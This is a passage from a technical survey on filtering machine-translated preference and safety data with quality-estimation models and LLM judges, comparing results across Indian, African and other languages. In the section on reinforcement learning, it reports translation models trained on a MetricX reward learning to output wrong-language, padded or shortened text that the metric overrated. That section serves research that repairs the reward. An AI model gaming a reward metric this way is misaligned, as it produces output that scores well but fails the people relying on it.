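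Telugu was the hardest pair for seven of the nine systems. In the 2023 and 2024 WMT competitions, QE systems also had a lower correlation with human ratings for Telugu than for any other Indian language. Noisy ratings don't explain this, because the Telugu raters agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91). The Marathi raters hardly agreed at all (0.08), yet Marathi has one of the highest correlations.

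Kanojia and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is the narrow range of quality in Telugu, where ratings have a standard deviation of 14.0 points out of 100, against 16.6 in Tamil. But according to the formula above, if the slope and noise were the same as in Tamil, the narrower range would lower the correlation only from 0.76 to about 0.70. Malayalam has by far the widest range of the six and still has the second-lowest correlation for CometKiwi-XL.

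The tokenizer breaks both Tamil and Telugu words into 2.43 pieces on average, so long words that split into many pieces don't explain the difference between the two languages either. The two languages also belong to the same family, and the same NLLB model produced most of the translations. A developer who had tested a filter on Tamil would have had no obvious reason to expect it to fail on Telugu.

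In every language pair with the necessary data, all nine systems had more trouble than usual with translations whose human rating conflicted with other evidence about their errors. Most of these translations were rated low for their language although a human editor had changed little in them. Some of the ratings may have been wrong, but a translation with one small, serious error would also get a low rating and few edits, and such errors can easily reverse a preference label.

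#### Offsets that run against quality

To study the offsets, Kanojia and colleagues fitted the formula separately for each language pair and correlated the nine offsets with each pair's average quality. They also ranked all the translations in one list, as a developer does when applying one threshold to several languages.

| Model | Correlation within a pair | Correlation in one list | Correlation of offset with quality |
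|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.671 | 0.554 | −0.44 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.621 | 0.655 | 0.23 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.623 | not reported | 0.64 |
| sarvam-m | 0.440 | not reported | 0.60 |

CometKiwi-XL is the only model in the table whose offset is negatively correlated with translation quality, and its ranking accuracy drops the most when all languages are in one list. The 2022 version ranks translations less well within each pair but better across the whole list. A positive correlation in the last column isn't ideal either, because the model then exaggerates real differences between languages, and a shared threshold is too strict for languages with worse translations.

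Nine language pairs are too few to be sure of these patterns. By the usual approximation, a correlation of −0.44 from nine points is compatible with a true value from about −0.86 to 0.31. A simpler measure, the correlation between CometKiwi-XL's average score and the average human rating in each pair, was −0.67 with eight pairs and −0.21 with nine. It rose to 0.12 when the team scored a larger set of 81,315 translations. Kanojia and colleagues treat this second measure as a diagnostic and base no claims on it.

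Mixing the two translation directions makes some models look more consistent with human ratings than they are. Average human ratings were between 68 and 84 for translations from English, but between 38 and 65 for translations into English. A model can get a high correlation across all nine language pairs just by giving lower scores to translations into English. GPT-5.5's average scores correlated with the human averages at 0.94 over all nine pairs, but at 0.52 over the six from English. For aya-expanse-32B, an open multilingual LLM, the correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.22. xCOMET-XL had the highest correlation over the six pairs from English, and its correlation over all nine was 0.91.

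So xCOMET-XL may give more comparable scores, while CometKiwi-XL ranks translations much better. Ranking usually matters more for filtering, because a developer can correct an offset afterwards, but no threshold can separate good translations from bad ones if their scores are in the wrong order.

Offsets can also differ between groups of texts within a language. Kanojia and colleagues compared two batches of English-to-Hindi translations whose human MQM scores averaged 97.6 in the first batch and 90.6 in the second. CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL both scored the second batch higher. CometKiwi-XL's correlation with the human scores was 0.28 and 0.22 within the batches but only 0.12 across both combined. The annotators may have been stricter in the second batch, which would explain some of the mismatch, but the 2022 CometKiwi scored the first batch higher, as the annotators did. Alignment data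 also mixes different kinds of text, such as casual chat, mathematics and safety prompts, so even a separate threshold for each language might favour some kinds over others.

#### Asking an LLM for a score

The prompted LLMs in the comparison were given the source text and the translation and asked to score the translation from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). They varied far more in ability than the trained models did. GPT-5.5 was about as good as the 2022 CometKiwi. The average correlation was 0.44 for sarvam-m and 0.40 for aya-expanse-32B, while three models with 3.4 billion parameters or fewer had correlations between 0.10 and 0.29.

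Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped aya-expanse-32B but hurt the small models. Llama-3.2-3B's average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.03, and the three small models returned no usable score for 14% to 55% of the texts. BharatGPT-3B, a model for Indian languages, gave a usable score for only 1.3% of the Telugu texts, although its developers list Telugu as a supported language.

These failures are easy to overlook. If a model repeats the end of the prompt and replies "Score (0-100): 88", software that takes the first number records a score of 0. Kanojia and colleagues accepted only replies with one unambiguous score. A developer who did the same would still have to decide what to do with texts that received no score, which could be much more common in some languages than in others.

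### Filtering translations into African languages

Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering improves a trained model, which the correlations above don't show. Their paper, *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, covers machine translation into 19 languages of sub-Saharan Africa. They translated English text with a 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model, producing more than 135 million examples, and scored these with three QE models: MetricX, a general model, and AfriCOMET and SSA-COMET, which are versions of COMET adapted to African languages. They kept the 2 million highest-scoring examples per language and used them to train Qwen3.5-2B to translate.

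The table shows how much each filter improves on training with a random selection, according to each metric. The last row uses chrF++, which measures how many character sequences and words a translation shares with a human reference. "Combined" averages the rescaled scores of the three QE models.

| Measured with | SSA-COMET filter | AfriCOMET filter | MetricX filter | Combined filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
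| COMET-22 | 0.94% | 0.80% | 0.28% | **1.08%** |
| SSA-COMET | **4.85%** | 3.02% | 2.25% | 4.32% |
| MetricX | 5.84% | 4.52% | **13.3%** | 9.57% |
| chrF++ | **1.22%** | 0% | −0.16% | 0.73% |

No filter was best on every measure. The SSA-COMET and MetricX filters each did best on their own metric, which is the interference described in section 3. On chrF++, which none of the filters used, the largest gain was 1.22%, and filtering with MetricX brought no gain. The combined score came first or second everywhere, so Gritta and colleagues adopted it. Simple averages did worse in the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues (section 3), but Gritta and colleagues combined only three models and first put their scores on a common scale.

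Gritta and colleagues attribute the moderate gains to the quality of the translations, which were already fairly good. Filtering helped much more with noisy web text, where a model trained on 1.76 billion selected tokens matched one trained on all 44.9 billion. Translated preference data are more like the fairly good translations than the web text, since one translation system produces all of them from clean English. But the study measured translation ability, and a filter that hardly changes that could still affect how well preference labels remain correct after translation.

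The team also tested filtering with the source and translation swapped. Results were 12% worse on MetricX and 3.1% worse on SSA-COMET than with filtering in the correct direction. The real loss may be smaller, because both metrics were part of the filter and chrF++ hardly changed. The mistake is still worth checking for, since a script that makes it runs normally and produces plausible scores.

### Languages the encoder barely knows

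A QE model can score text in any language, including languages that were rare or absent in its encoder's training data. Ibrahim and colleagues examined this with professional translations between 204 language varieties, covering 41,412 translation directions. They expected a reliable evaluator to give high scores because the translations were good.

All nine evaluators gave the highest average scores when their documentation listed both languages as supported. When it listed only one, support for the target language mattered more. ReMedy, a QE model with 9 billion parameters, gave an average of 0.72 when it supported only the target language and 0.52 when it supported only the source. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were 0.65 and 0.41. This is a problem for translated alignment data, where the source is always English and the target may be a language the evaluator barely supports.

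In 18% of the directions, even the evaluator with the highest average scored these professional translations below 0.5. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend filtering cautiously there, because a strict threshold would remove good translations. High scores for good translations don't show that an evaluator can filter reliably, because it may also score bad translations highly, and the experiment contained no bad ones.

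#### Hausa and Fongbe

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compares two West African languages, of which only Hausa is among the 100 languages used to train XLM-RoBERTa, the encoder behind COMET. Four LLMs from 2024 and 2025 translated English sentences into both languages. In the table, the automatic scores come from 2,500 sentences and the human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from 50. BLEU counts word sequences that a translation shares with a reference.

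| Translator | Fongbe: BLEU | Fongbe: COMET | Fongbe: human | Hausa: COMET | Hausa: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.18 | 0.356 | 2.20 | 0.584 | 3.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.97 | 0.365 | 1.03 | 0.597 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.87 | 0.375 | 1.05 | 0.587 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.432 | not rated | 0.450 | not rated |

For Fongbe, COMET ranked the four systems in the opposite order to BLEU. It ranked Qwen2.5-7B first, although the researchers considered its output too poor to show to the raters, and Gemini last, although the raters clearly preferred it. A filter that used these scores would keep the worst translations. For Hausa, COMET ranked Qwen2.5-7B far behind the others, but it still placed Claude above GPT-4o Mini, although the raters preferred GPT-4o Mini.

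Adjovi and colleagues suspect that the encoder represents all text in these languages in almost the same way. Its vectors for different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. But the similarity was just as high in Hausa, where COMET worked better, so it can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest measuring this similarity before relying on a metric in a new language. A high value is a warning, but this check would not have shown that COMET worked better in Hausa than in Fongbe.

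The comparison is small and only indirectly concerns QE, because the version of COMET the researchers used also takes a reference translation as input. Many of the Fongbe references were poor, with some text in the wrong language. Bad references wouldn't affect a reference-free model, but its scores would depend entirely on how well its encoder represents Fongbe.

#### Coverage on the source side

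BLASER 3, a QE model that Alastruey and colleagues developed for Omnilingual MT, has the widest language coverage of any reference-free model they know of. It covers more than 1,600 source languages, but alignment data are translated from English, so filtering them requires coverage of the target languages.

The same team collected human ratings of translations in 161 directions, which they say is the largest number so far. Their systems can produce at least partly useful translations into about 1,200 languages, so most of these languages have no ratings to check a QE model against. They also warn that, at this scale, many systems produce text that looks fluent but is unintelligible or not in the target language.

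### Blind spots that reinforcement learning exposed

*Mending the Holes* lists several kinds of bad output that QE models overrate. The researchers found them by training translation models with MetricX as the reward and looking at what the models learned to do. In one example, a model had to translate an English sentence about gymnasts' safety into Chinese.

- **Wrong language:** a Korean translation received 97.9 out of 100 from xCOMET and only 2.36 error points out of 25 from MetricX.
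- **No translation:** an English paraphrase of the sentence received 3.08 error points from MetricX.
- **Added content:** a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training received 2.05 error points.
- **Repetition:** a translation that appeared twice, the second time under a heading, received 2.91 error points.

The last item relies on the ability of MetricX and xCOMET to also score a translation against a reference. If a translation appears twice, the model may treat the second copy as a reference that matches the first.

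When LLaMAX, a multilingual LLM, was trained with MetricX as the only reward, the share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. Its translations also shrank to an average of 40 tokens, while the references averaged 62. Filtering doesn't cause this drift (section 1), but translation models make the same mistakes without such training. Before it, only 83% of LLaMAX's translations into Swahili were in Swahili. The examples above are in Chinese, so a developer can't assume that QE catches these errors even in well-supported languages.

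The researchers repaired the reward by adding two checks that would also work in a filter. The first rejects translations in the wrong language. It uses GlotLID to identify the language. GlotLID recognises more than 1,600 languages but had trouble with text that mixes them, so the researchers added a tool that masks the foreign passages. This check reduced the share of wrong-language output to 4.0%.

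The other check matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Unmatched words in the source suggest an omission, and unmatched words in the translation suggest an addition. With both checks, the average length was 65 tokens, close to that of the references. However, word matching needs an encoder that supports the target language, and the one they used supports just over 100 languages. Word matching might fail in Fongbe for the same reason as the QE model.

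### Adjusting the filter to each language pair

The most direct way to correct an offset is to set a separate threshold for each translation direction. A developer can score trusted human translations in each direction and set the threshold a fixed distance below their typical score. In the example with offsets of 0.55 and 0.45, if the human translations have a quality of 0.95, they score 0.93 in the first language and 0.83 in the second. Setting each threshold 0.13 below these scores, at 0.80 and 0.70, requires a quality of 0.625 in both languages.

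This works only if the slopes are equal. If the slope in the second language were 0.2, human translations there would score 0.64, and a threshold of 0.51 would let through any text with a quality above 0.30. Gritta and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring the distance in units of the spread of the human scores:

$$z = 0.6745 \cdot \frac{x - \text{median}}{\text{MAD}}$$

Here $x$ is the score of a new translation, and the median comes from human translations in the same direction. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of their scores from that median. The constant makes $z$ comparable to a number of standard deviations. A flatter slope brings the human scores closer together, which shrinks the MAD and makes the filter stricter on raw scores. But if most of the spread is noise, the correction fails because the MAD measures that noise.

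Gritta and colleagues calibrated these values on about 352,000 human translations, which many languages don't have. FLORES-200, the test set that Ibrahim and colleagues used, has about 2,000 professionally translated sentences in each of its 204 language varieties. That is enough to estimate a median, but scores for single sentences may not be a good guide to scores for long chatbot responses.

Developers can also choose a different QE model for each direction. Ibrahim and colleagues propose using the one with the highest average score on professional translations, but this rule favours lenient models. CometKiwi-XL had the highest average in only about 0.1% of their directions, yet it outperformed GPT-5.5 in eight of the nine language pairs where Kanojia and colleagues compare them. It would be sounder to choose the model whose scores correlate best with human ratings of both good and bad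 translations, but few low-resource languages have such ratings. Without them, a developer could use software to delete part of each trusted translation or swap it for the translation of another sentence, then check which QE model most reliably scores the damaged version lower than the original. This test would rule out models that fail completely in a language, but not those that miss subtle errors.

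The easiest remedy is to filter by percentile within each language, for example by dropping the lowest-scoring 20%. This removes the effect of the offset and needs no human translations or ratings. But it drops the same share of translations from every language, even if some languages have a larger share of bad ones. A 20% cutoff would have kept 80% of both the Hausa and the Fongbe translations above, although even the best system received an average rating of only 2.20 out of 5 for Fongbe.

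To find out how many translations are bad, a developer needs people who can read the language. If a native speaker checks 100 random translations and finds 10 bad ones, the true share is probably between 6% and 17%, which is precise enough to decide roughly what share of the translations to keep. Repeating this check for many languages takes a lot of work. The benchmark in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script, including 101 classed as low-resource. Checking 100 texts in each of those 101 would take more than 10,000 judgements and speakers of dozens of languages.

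At that scale, developers can at least screen for outliers by comparing each translation with the others in its language and flagging those with an unusually low score or an unusual length relative to the English text. Unlike a fixed percentile cutoff, this method flags more texts in languages with more obvious failures. It fails when most of the translations are bad, because bad translations are then typical and don't get flagged.

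A better threshold doesn't help for such languages. Adjovi and colleagues suggest keeping Hausa translations with a COMET score above 0.55 as training data, but advise against using the Fongbe translations at all.

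## Filtering with an LLM judge

Unlike a QE model, an LLM judge can compare the two responses directly, but developers don't always use it that way. Some only ask it to rate each translation's quality, which QE already estimates. Others translate everything back into English first, so the judge doesn't have to read the target language.

| Use | What the judge reads | What it returns | Weak point |
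|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the translation | One English text and its translation | A score or a list of errors | Accurate translations with wrong labels pass |
| Judging the pair again | The translated prompt and both translated responses | The better response, to compare with the English label | The judge may read the language badly |
| Judging after back-translation | The same texts, translated back into English | The better response, or a label such as "harmful" | The trip back can hide errors or add new ones |

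### Rating the translation

GEMBA-MQM prompts a GPT model to list the errors in a translation and their severity, following the MQM scheme, and derives a score from the list. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) used it to filter a safety benchmark for African languages. Each item pairs a policy of five to eight rules for a chatbot with a conversation that follows or breaks them. LLMs wrote both in English, starting from questions by experts in six African countries, and Google Translate translated them. The filter kept an item only if its policy and its conversation both scored above 70 out of 100, which is the minimum rule from section 3.

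| Language | Mean score, conversations | Mean score, policies | Share of items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akan | 97.9 | 94.7 | 100% |
| Ewe | 96.9 | 95.3 | 100% |
| Swahili | 97.0 | 93.3 | 100% |
| Zulu | 96.4 | 82.9 | 92% |
| Xhosa | 95.3 | 69.7 | 67% |
| Hausa | 93.3 | 66.4 | 59% |
| Yoruba | 92.4 | 54.3 | 45% |
| Luganda | 94.5 | 62.1 | 45% |
| Nyanja | 93.0 | 48.6 | 27% |
| Igbo | 92.4 | 42.6 | 25% |
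| Tumbuka | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% |

The last column is calculated from the number of items before and after filtering. The filter kept 2,307 of 3,572 items (65%), and outside Tumbuka, which items it kept depended mostly on the policies. The Tumbuka scores are so close to zero that they look more like a breakdown in the translation or the scoring than ordinary bad translations.

Policies in Akan and Ewe scored about 95, while those in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba scored between 43 and 66. This is surprising because Akan and Ewe have less text online than the other three languages. Google Translate may have done better in Akan and Ewe. Or the judge may be too weak in these two languages to detect mistakes, in which case the filter was most lenient in the languages it was worst at judging. Native speakers checked only Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, so the study doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

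The threshold also came from those checks. One native speaker per language reviewed 20 items, and Abdullahi and colleagues concluded that meaning survived at scores of 70 and above. They then applied 70 to every language, acknowledging that this assumes scores are comparable across languages (the offset problem from section 5). A sample of 20 items can reveal only gross failures. Even if all 20 had scored 70 or above and none had changed in meaning, up to about 14% of the passing items in that language could still be faulty.

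A threshold of 70 may also be too low for preference data. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) subtracts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. If the scores in the table use the same weights, a translation with a single critical error, such as a missing "not", gets 75 and passes.

#### Five scores instead of a list

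The FAITH rubric rates translations from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria: fluency, accuracy, idiomaticity, terminology and handling of format. Paul and colleagues used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct to score their Hindi translations and kept only those with a 5 on every criterion, which removed about half of the data. Even if 87% of translations got a 5 on each criterion, this filter would remove about half of them, assuming the five scores were unrelated.

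Fluency and idiomaticity have little effect on whether a label still holds after translation (section 2). Reusing the prompt also creates a problem, because the judge has to enter 0 for any criterion that doesn't apply, and terminology doesn't apply to text without specialised terms. A filter that requires a 5 on all five criteria would therefore discard a lot of ordinary conversation. The prompt also rules out explanations, so a developer can't see which word lowered a translation's score.

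Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, used the same rubric for a safety dataset in nine languages but set the threshold at 3.5 to remove as little as possible. They reasoned that small changes in meaning do no harm as long as text that is unsafe in English remains unsafe in translation. They tested for this with a separate label check, described below.

Paul and colleagues added a second check, an LLM judge that reads the translated prompt with one translated response, without the English, and scores the response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. This can catch damage that a comparison with the source misses, such as a response that no longer answers its prompt. Keeping only high-scoring responses makes sense for ordinary training conversations but not for preference pairs, where the rejected response is supposed to be worse. For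 example, a rejected response that advises ironing a wine stain dry deserves a 1 for correctness. A filter requiring at least a 4 would remove the pairs with the largest difference in quality between the two responses.

The same scores would be more useful for comparing the two responses in a pair. A developer could drop the pair if the chosen response no longer scored higher than the rejected one. The paper doesn't describe this comparison, but it would need no new prompt or extra calls to the judge.

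#### Asking questions about both texts

Another way to rate a translation is to test whether it contains the same information as the source. *Cross-Examination Framework* (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to write ten yes/no questions about the source, all with the answer "yes", and answer them from the translation. A "no" points to a contradiction and an "I don't know" to an omission. The LLM also writes ten questions about the translation and answers them from the source to detect invented content. The AskQE method from section 4 is similar but uses back-translation.

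They compared the mismatches with errors that experts had marked in English-to-Japanese translations. Mismatches corresponded to 78.4% of the 852 errors that changed the meaning but only 23.3% of the 2,316 others, most of which concerned grammar or style. This selectivity suits preference data, whereas FAITH penalises style as heavily as meaning. However, one LLM, DeepSeek-V3, decided both which errors changed the meaning and which mismatches corresponded to them. The experiment also doesn't count mismatches where the experts had found nothing wrong, so there may be many false alarms.

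The number of questions also matters. For translations by a weak model, the variance of one of the scores fell from 145 with three questions to 15 with ten, and using twenty did not lower it further. Always asking ten questions would cover a long response less thoroughly than a short one, and the questions could easily miss the deciding detail.

### Judging the pair again in the target language

To check the label itself, a developer gives the judge the translated prompt and both translated responses, without the label, and asks which response is better. If the judge's choice differs from the English label, the pair is suspect. This can catch a label that is wrong even though the translation is flawless, as with the Spanish rhymes for "Moon" in section 2.

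The results depend on how well the judge handles the language. In 2024, Gureja and colleagues found that LLMs prompted as judges scored 3 percentage points lower on average on the 23 translated versions of their test set than on the English version, and 6 points lower at worst. Reward models that output a number, and models trained with DPO and used as implicit reward models, lost more than 8 points on average and over 13 at worst. The ten best models lost about 6 points on chat and on safety, but only about 2 on reasoning. In easy chat comparisons, the prompted LLMs lost only 0.6 to 2.8 points, while two of the other models lost more than 20.

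The same study used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, to compare each model's choices in English with its choices in another language. More accurate models were not always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B but changed its choices between languages more often. Most of the changes were in general chat, a category that has no verifiable answers and includes much preference data.

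Newer judges have nearly closed the gap on this test. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on data in 72 languages and compared them with other judges.

| Judge | English original | 23 languages | MM-Eval, 18 languages | IndoPref, Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 72.2% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6% | 89.0% | 76.3% | 68.4% |
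| RM-R1-32B | 90.9% | 88.0% | 80.6% | 69.3% |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 79.7% | 79.5% | 77.3% | 48.2% |

Most of these judges lose less than two points between the English test and its translations, shown in the first two columns. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports that a still newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reaches 90.8% across the 23 languages, against 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge in the 2024 study. The other two columns are less encouraging. M-Prometheus-14B got nearly 80% on the translated test but scored slightly below chance on IndoPref, a set of Indonesian preferences. IndoPref may contain closer or more subjective comparisons. Still, a judge's accuracy on translated English pairs is a poor predictor of its accuracy on other pairs.

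#### Languages the judge barely knows

The 23 languages all have plenty of text. *UbuntuGuard* gives some indication of how judges perform in languages with less. The judge decides whether a translated conversation breaks the policy, and the correct answer comes from the English version. The F1 score in the table combines missed violations and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | All in English | Conversation in an African language | Policy and conversation in an African language |
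|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen-3.1 8B | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |

GPT-OSS-120B lost about one point between English and the 23 languages, but here it lost 14 points with the policy still in English and 30 with everything translated. Some of the loss could come from translations that changed the correct answer, though these items had already passed the GEMBA-MQM filter. With the policy in English, selected judges misclassified 19% of the Swahili items and 41% of the Ewe items. Ewe is also the language in which every item passed the translation filter. Abdullahi and colleagues attribute the Ewe error rate to models being very weak in the language, which would be a reason to distrust the high GEMBA-MQM scores too.

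Three of the four judges in the table did better when the policy stayed in English. Anugraha and colleagues likewise found that judges were most accurate when the instructions, the rubric and the judges' own reasoning were in English and only the texts being compared were in another language. Translating the instructions hurt small models most. A developer who wants to re-judge Hindi pairs should therefore keep the judge's prompt in English.

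#### False alarms outnumber wrong labels

Even an accurate judge flags many correct labels, because most labels are correct. In the invented collection from section 4, 600 of the 10,000 pairs are corrupted. A filter could drop every pair on which the judge disagrees with the label. The share of corrupted pairs it catches depends on how translation changed them. If translation clearly reversed the preference, a judge that is right 90% of the time catches 90% of them. If translation only erased the margin between the responses, the judge can only guess and catches half.

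| Judge's accuracy | State of the corrupted pairs | Corrupted pairs caught | Sound pairs dropped | Corrupted share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Clearly reversed | 540 | 940 | 0.7% |
| 90% | Margin gone | 300 | 940 | 3.4% |
| 70% | Clearly reversed | 420 | 2,820 | 2.7% |
| 70% | Margin gone | 300 | 2,820 | 4.4% |

The QE filter in section 4 left 4.5% bad pairs and dropped 1,760 sound ones. A good judge does much better. A judge that scores 70%, roughly what several of the models above score on IndoPref, drops far more sound data and, if the margins have merely vanished, leaves the collection hardly any cleaner.

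The sound pairs it drops are those on which the judge's preference differs from the English label, so they aren't a random sample either. If the judge is biased towards long answers, it will disagree most often with labels that favour a short one, and the remaining pairs will teach the model to write at length.

The developer can reduce this problem by having the same judge compare the English originals too, and dropping a pair only if the judge agreed with the label in English but disagrees in translation. For the harmful and benign prompts in section 4, Gemma contradicted the dataset's label on 13.3% of the translations, but only about 4.7% of all translations were cases where it contradicted the label after agreeing with it in English. This control would have cut the number of flagged texts by almost two thirds.

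The filter also needs to control for the order of the two responses, because judges tend to favour whichever comes first. Anugraha and colleagues note this bias as an advantage for the model they always placed first in one of their evaluations. If the chosen response always came first, the judge would accept wrong labels. Judging each pair in both orders and dropping it only if the judge prefers the rejected response both times removes most of the problem, but doubles the number of judge calls.

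#### One set of answers, two judges

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott had two judges compare answers from a small model before and after preference training. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B preferred the trained version in all seven languages, with win rates between 55.5% and 66.3%. Magistral-Small, which scores 78.9% on the 23-language test, gave the trained version a win rate below 50% in Danish and English and just above 50% in Italian. Magistral-Small is the less accurate judge, so its results are presumably the ones to doubt, but a developer who had used only that judge would have reached a different conclusion about Danish, English and Italian.

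They also tested a larger model in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, again with LLM judges and no human raters. The 23-language test includes none of these four, so the judges' scores on it don't show how well they read Irish or Maltese.

### Translating back and judging in English

If LLM judges work best in English, one way around their weakness in other languages is to translate the text back into English before judging it. Joshi and colleagues did this for eight languages, including Hindi and Thai. They used Google Translate to translate the English texts into each language and back. A safety classifier then labelled the original and the back-translation, and they kept a sample only if the two labels matched. The classifier only has to judge English text, but the method still relies on machine translation to handle the other languages.

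Before translating, they had also rewritten culturally specific examples for each target culture, because a joke about one group may mean little elsewhere. Four LLMs voted on a new safety label for each rewritten example, and the team discarded those whose label had changed. This step is worth copying where labels depend on culture, since back-translation would not reveal that a label no longer fits.

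For preference pairs, the developer would back-translate the prompt and both responses and have the judge choose between them in English. Checking only for harm or refusal would not be enough, because it would miss a reversed preference between two safe responses that both comply. Using harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared safety-trained models with copies from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. GPT-5-mini picked the more helpful response in six languages. On two of three test sets, refusals explained little of its preferences. When both responses complied, the usual reason for preferring one was that it was more informative.

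#### Errors that disappear on the way back

Back-translation can undo the error that the check is meant to catch. *Una grulla*, the mistranslated crane from section 3, comes back into English as "A crane", which looks like a perfect answer to a question about building machinery. The nurses from section 4, whom the Czech translation turned into women, come back as "nurses". *Pronto* and *colimbo* come back as "soon" and "loon", which rhyme with "Moon" again. In these cases, English either uses one word for both the right and the wrong meaning or restores a form that the translation lost. Text that the translator left in English passes most easily, since there is nothing to translate back.

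A round trip can also hide awkward phrasing, wrong formality and missing cultural nuance, according to Skorobogat and colleagues, for example when the second translator smooths out clumsy wording. They argue that current LLMs largely avoid this problem because they reproduce awkward phrasing faithfully when told to. Their main evidence is that the models ranked in much the same order on 60 difficult texts, with idioms, ambiguous words and shifts of tone, as on ordinary texts. This supports using round trips to compare translators, but it doesn't show that any particular error survives the translation back, which is what a filter needs.

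The filter can also make the opposite mistake, discarding a good sample because back-translation introduced an error. Joshi and colleagues accept this loss. If translation changes 300 labels in 10,000, and back-translation hides 90 of these changes and introduces errors into 5% of the 9,700 sound pairs, the check flags 210 pairs with changed labels and 485 sound ones. Only about three in ten flagged pairs then have changed labels. Both kinds of mistake become more common in languages that are harder to translate.

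#### How much survives a round trip

Skorobogat and colleagues measured how much meaning translation loses by sending 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each and back into English. An LLM judge then compared the results with the originals. The table gives the share of texts that scored at least 80 out of 100, the usual threshold for a faithful translation.

| Translator | Well-resourced chains | Medium | Low-resource |
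|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.0% | 81.3% | 32.0% |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8% | 80.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3% | 57.7% | 1.0% |

The share of texts kept differs greatly between the two low-resource chains. Gemini-3-Flash kept 78.5% of the texts translated through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, but 40% of those translated through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Gemma-4-31B kept 60% and 4%, respectively.

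A back-translation check uses two translations, while these chains use five, so the check should lose less. If every step in the South American chain were equally damaging, Gemini-3-Flash would bring about 69% of texts back from a single language without serious alteration. If all the damage came from the four steps into and out of Quechua and Guarani, it would bring back about 63% from either of those languages. The same calculations give 20% to 28% for Gemma-4-31B. These estimates are rough because errors add up and a text doesn't simply pass or fail at each step. A text that scores below 80 may also keep its label. But with a third or more of the texts coming back seriously altered, a judge of Guarani data would often be assessing damage from the translation back.

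Slang and colloquial passages passed least often, at 31% averaged over all models, compared with 62% for passages that tested plain literal meaning. A filter of this kind would probably remove more casual chat than factual explanation, whether or not the labels had changed.

### Lenient judges and related judges

Scores from an overly generous LLM judge are of little use for filtering, because they barely differ between texts. When Al Sahili and colleagues had an LLM compare their translated prompts with the English sources, the mean score for meaning was 4.98 out of 5. If the judge gave whole numbers, no more than about 2% of the texts can have scored below 5, so even the strictest cutoff would remove almost nothing. The translations may well have been good, since section 4 estimated that only about 2% of the labels had really changed. But the score can't rank the texts that scored 5, which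 include accurate translations of borderline requests.

The judge that Paul and colleagues used was far stricter, failing half of the texts on a scale with the same maximum score. The languages, texts and prompts all differed, so this comparison does not show which judge is stricter in general. However, a cutoff copied from one project can be meaningless in another.

Another worry about their design is that LLMs may favour text from models like themselves. The main translator was Llama-3.1-405B, and the judge was also a version of Llama 3.1. The judge gave full marks to half of the Llama translations, compared with 45% of Google's translations of the training conversations and 40% of Google's translations of the preference data. It also preferred the Llama versions in direct comparisons, most clearly for instruction-following, code and tool use.

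Those are the categories where selective translation should help (section 2), so the judge may have been right. Nobody has tested whether a judge from another model family, or a group of Hindi speakers, would have preferred the same translations by the same amount. Until someone does, it is safer to use a judge unrelated to the translator, especially when the scores are used to choose between two translators rather than just to filter the output of one.

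### Checking an answer instead of asking for an opinion

Developers can check translated mathematics problems without judging their quality by having a model solve each one and comparing its result with the known answer. If the model solves the English version but repeatedly fails the translated one, the translation probably lost something important. For a preference pair, software can also compare the final answer in each translated response with the correct one. If the chosen response was right and the rejected one wrong in English, the same should be true in Swahili.

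The method works only on problems that are easy for the model. According to Anugraha and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B solves 94.7% of MGSM, a set of school-level problems in 11 languages, so a failure there suggests a bad translation. A failure on a competition problem isn't useful evidence of one. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted a strong Qwen3 model's mistakes on translated competition problems and found that nearly all came from faulty reasoning, and that none in French, Russian or Thai came from misunderstanding the question. A developer should therefore leave out problems that the model can't reliably solve in English.

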